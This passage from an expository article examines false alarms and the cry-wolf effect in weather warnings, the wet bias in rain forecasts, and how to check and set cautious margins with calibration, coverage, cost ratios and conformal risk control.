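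Lim and colleagues found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Participants estimated the false-alarm rate at 39% on average, while the actual average for their counties was 87 to 88%. The actual rate did not predict whether they reported taking protective action. People who believed false alarms were more common were slightly more likely to have acted. After a false alarm, 58% said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings, and 38% said they would second-guess them.

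This is weaker evidence against a cry-wolf effect than the sample size suggests. Participants reported their own past behavior, and the counties had averaged only about 13 warnings each over five years. With so few warnings, measured rates would vary across counties with a standard deviation of at least 9 percentage points even if every county had the same underlying rate. The observed standard deviation was 14 to 15 points. Much of the difference between counties was therefore probably noise, which would hide a modest effect.

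Lim and colleagues list a 2015 study of winter weather warnings by LeClerc and Joslyn as evidence against a false-alarm effect, but the headline of Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) presents the same study as evidence for one.

A randomized experiment avoids the differences between places. In *False and missed alarms in seasonal forecasts affect individual adaptation choices*, Hembach-Stunden, Vorlaufer and Engel (2024) had people in the UK play ten seasons of an online game. Each season, participants saw a forecast and decided how many of their 500 points to spend on protection against extreme weather. For the first nine seasons, one group had an accurate forecasting system, in which 28% of warnings were false, a second group had a system in which 57% were false, and a third had a system that often failed to warn of extreme seasons.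 Everyone had the accurate system in the last season.

False alarms lowered what participants would pay after a warning (the cry-wolf effect) but did not change what they would pay without one. Missed alarms made them pay more in both cases. All of these effects were small compared with the effect of the stated probability, and participants in every group still paid more when the forecast risk was higher. The design shows cause and effect, but spending points in a game is very different from deciding whether your family should shelter.

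Reducing false alarms can also mean missing more real events. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* describes how US forecasters raised their threshold for issuing a warning while their skill stayed the same. Between 2011 and 2015, the share of warnings that were false fell from 73% to 70%, and the share of tornadoes detected fell from 75% to 58%. If each detected tornado corresponds to one warning, then for every 100 tornadoes the change prevented about 68 false alarms but led to 17 more missed tornadoes, or about four fewer false alarms per extra miss. The change was therefore worthwhile only if missing a tornado is less than four times as bad as a false alarm, including any loss of trust.

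Such a low ratio is hard to believe, although a missed tornado is often a weak one. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and the length of advance warning affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the weather service could not save lives by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false alarms. But the emphasis on false alarms has continued. Researchers at IDA, a US nonprofit that analyzes government programs, found that the service had met its false-alarm goal in nine of the last 12 years but consistently missed its goals for detection and advance warning.

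These studies suggest that people respond somewhat less to warnings after false alarms, but not that they soon stop listening. A designer should raise the cost assigned to a false alarm to account for lost trust, then measure how often people act on the warnings. Stating the probability with each warning may help more than changing the threshold slightly.

### The wet bias

Weather forecasters' "wet bias", a tendency to forecast rain more often than it falls, is a popular example of miscalibration that benefits the audience. Guler and colleagues suggest that it reflects unequal costs of error, because people mind unexpected rain at a picnic much more than unexpected sunshine.

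*Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) documents the bias in data from 42 US locations over 14 months. When The Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain for the same day, it rained only 5.5% of the time. The average same-day forecast was 23%, and rain fell in 18% of cases. The gap was about 9 percentage points in the warmer half of the year and 3 in the colder half.

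Bickel and Kim offer a more mundane explanation. The channel's forecasters changed the probabilities only indirectly, by editing a description of the weather, for example from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder". Software then adjusted the numbers to match. It counted any probability up to 29% as dry and seemed to treat all dry forecasts as nearly equivalent, which could have distorted the low probabilities without anyone intending it.

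The pattern of errors also doesn't fit a single cost ratio. Reporting a true 5.5% chance as 20% multiplies the odds by 4.3. If forecasters had weighted rain this way at every probability, rain would have followed only about 19% of their 50% forecasts. But Bickel and Kim found that same-day forecasts between 40% and 90% were well calibrated. Calibration data alone can't rule out the possibility that forecasters exaggerated only small chances, where rain would surprise people most.

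Even a deliberate wet bias would help only some listeners. Suppose someone considers getting wet four times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing, so they take one when the chance of rain is at least 20%. If the forecast is 20% but the true chance is 5.5%, taking the umbrella has an expected loss of 0.95, compared with 0.22 for leaving it at home, because the forecaster and the listener have both allowed for the harm of getting wet. Someone who considers getting wet 20 times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing should take one at anything above 5%, and would have done so with an accurate forecast too. The bias is useful mainly to people who treat a 20% forecast as "no rain" however much they mind getting wet, and they might do better with plain advice to take an umbrella, along with an unbiased probability.

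### Checking whether the caution was worth it

The checks below are in order, because a failure in an early one makes the later ones hard to interpret.

Calibration comes first, before anyone applies costs. If the costs are already in the training loss, the designer has to recover the ordinary probabilities before testing them. The test is to group cases by stated probability and compare each group with what happened. Bickel and Kim allowed for chance with the range

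f ± 2.576 √(f(1 − f)/N)

where f is the stated probability and N the number of forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated, the observed frequency falls in this range 99% of the time. The Weather Channel gave a same-day forecast of 20% on 4,930 occasions, so the range was 18.5 to 21.5%, and the observed 5.5% was a clear failure. In a safety system, the most serious failure is a group of cases with a low stated risk in which the danger occurs much more often than stated.

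The second check is coverage, meaning how often the outcome stays within the chosen quantile. Overall coverage can be on target while coverage in one group is too low. If a fifth of all stops are on wet roads, a 90% quantile can cover exactly 90% of stops but only 80% of the wet ones and 92.5% of the dry ones. The designer should therefore measure coverage separately for each group that matters and for each level of predicted uncertainty. Coverage that falls as predicted uncertainty rises suggests that the margin isn't growing enough. Coverage far above the target is also a failure, and usually means that someone has stacked margins. A small group may need more data before its coverage can be judged, because a correct 90% quantile could easily cover anywhere from 84 to 96 of 100 wet stops.

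Third, the designer should calculate the expected cost over the range of cost ratios that people might reasonably defend. Guler and colleagues report that a university institute that forecast Iowa's state tax revenue considered shortfalls from one to ten times as costly as surpluses of the same size. The table extends the comparison from their simulation, described earlier, to four quantiles and four ratios. It shows the average loss when forecasting too low is the worse error.

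| Quantile forecast | Ratio 1 | Ratio 2.3 | Ratio 4 | Ratio 9 | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.58 | 2.53 | 2.51 | 2.49 | 3.22 |
| 70% | 2.92 | 2.23 | 1.89 | 1.54 | 3.66 |
| 80% | 3.45 | 2.35 | 1.80 | 1.25 | 4.24 |
| 90% | 4.36 | 2.75 | 1.95 | 1.14 | 5.18 |

The weights on the two errors always add up to the same total, so each column is best read on its own. If the ratio could be anything from 2.3 to 9, the 80% quantile is a good choice because its loss is at most about 10% above the best in each of those columns. The 90% quantile's loss is 23% above the best at a ratio of 2.3, and the 70% quantile's loss is 35% above the best at a ratio of 9. The cautious version fails the check if it beats the plain one only at ratios nobody would defend.

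The fourth check is how much caution reduces ordinary performance, measured in lap times, refused requests or whatever else suits the system's purpose. The result should be a ratio, such as the number of needless refusals for each harmful answer prevented. The clearest failure is losing performance without becoming safer, as in the simulated race where a heavier penalty made the car both slower and more likely to leave the track. Another is losing more performance than necessary. To detect that, a designer can adjust the ordinary model's threshold until it raises as many false alarms as the cautious model, as Kim and colleagues did with their pedestrian detector, and then compare the misses.

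Finally, testers should check how the policy behaves in new situations, such as on an unfamiliar road surface or in a city with different traffic. A good margin grows when the model has less evidence. It is a bad sign if the predicted uncertainty stays the same while the errors double, or if the policy keeps erring toward the side that was safe in the training data. Testers should also trigger the cautious action where it could do harm, such as on a motorway. They should repeat the tests after anyone retunes a later stage, because tuning can undo good advice, as it did with the aircraft networks whose asymmetric loss had widened the gaps between scores.

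### Setting a margin with a guarantee

If a margin fails the coverage check, a designer can reset it using held-out data. Conformal risk control does this with a guarantee that holds for any number of cases and any model. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's output until it contains the truth at a chosen rate.

Let λ be the margin, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss that this margin would have caused in the ith of n held-out cases. The loss must never rise as the margin grows, and it must never exceed some number B. The designer picks a tolerable average loss α and uses the smallest λ for which

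(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra B accounts for the next case, whose loss is unknown, by assuming that loss is as large as possible. The method guarantees that the expected loss on that case is at most α.

For example, suppose the loss is 1 if the car stops short and 0 otherwise, and the target is 10%. With 99 held-out stops, the condition is (short stops + 1)/100 ≤ 0.1, so the designer chooses the smallest margin that leaves at most nine stops short. A target of 1% allows no short stops, and a lower target would require more data.

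The loss can also reflect how bad each miss is. Suppose the loss is the shortfall in metres, capped at 10, and the target average is half a metre. The 99 shortfalls may then total at most 40 metres. The full pinball loss would not work here, because it rises again once the margin is too long. The designer has to limit only the dangerous error and let the method find the smallest margin that meets the target.

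The method also adds little caution beyond what the target requires. Under mild conditions, the expected loss is at least α − 2B/(n + 1). For a miss rate and 1,000 cases, that is at most 0.2 percentage points below the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on a model that outlines polyps in images of the gut, aiming to miss 10% of each polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 images for setting the threshold and 781 for testing, the average share missed was 9.87%.

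Miss rates varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points between splits, so if the results were roughly normal, nearly half the splits missed more than 10%. The guarantee still holds because, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the expectation covers the random choice of held-out data as well as the new case. But a designer has only one set of held-out data and may be unlucky. In the braking example with a 1% target and 99 stops, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate is above 1% and a 14% chance that it is above 2%. The Neyman-Pearson method described earlier gives 95% confidence that the true miss rate is within the limit, but for a 1% limit it needs 299 dangerous cases.

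Some useful losses do not fall steadily as caution increases. A model that answers only when its confidence is above a threshold is one example. Raising the threshold removes right answers as well as wrong ones, so the error rate among the remaining answers can go up. The original method can fail badly on such losses. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that a guarantee is still possible if the procedure is stable, meaning that adding or removing one case hardly changes the result. For answering above a confidence threshold, the permitted error rate α grows by at most

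2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K] / (n + 1)

With the cases sorted by confidence, K is the largest number of places the threshold moves when any one case is dropped. For a 10% target and 1,000 cases, an average K of 3 adds half a percentage point. An average K of 100 adds 18 points, and the guarantee is then of little use. A model whose confidence separates right answers from wrong ones tends to have a small K. Angelopoulos also applies the approach to predictions of reoffending, where it corrects bias across overlapping groups defined by race and sex.

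*A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) gives a way to improve any valid conformal risk control procedure and extends it to several risks at once.

All but one of these methods assume only that the held-out cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The exception is the non-monotonic method for general losses, which requires independent cases. Stops recorded in summer are not exchangeable with a stop in winter, so a margin set on the summer stops carries no guarantee in winter. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) relaxes the assumption by giving more weight to the held-out cases most relevant to the new one, but the guarantee weakens as the cases become less alike.

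A system that acts can itself break the assumption that future stops will resemble the recorded ones. A car with a longer margin brakes earlier, which changes how other drivers react and so changes later stops. The designer therefore has to record new stops with the new margin in place and measure the miss rate again.
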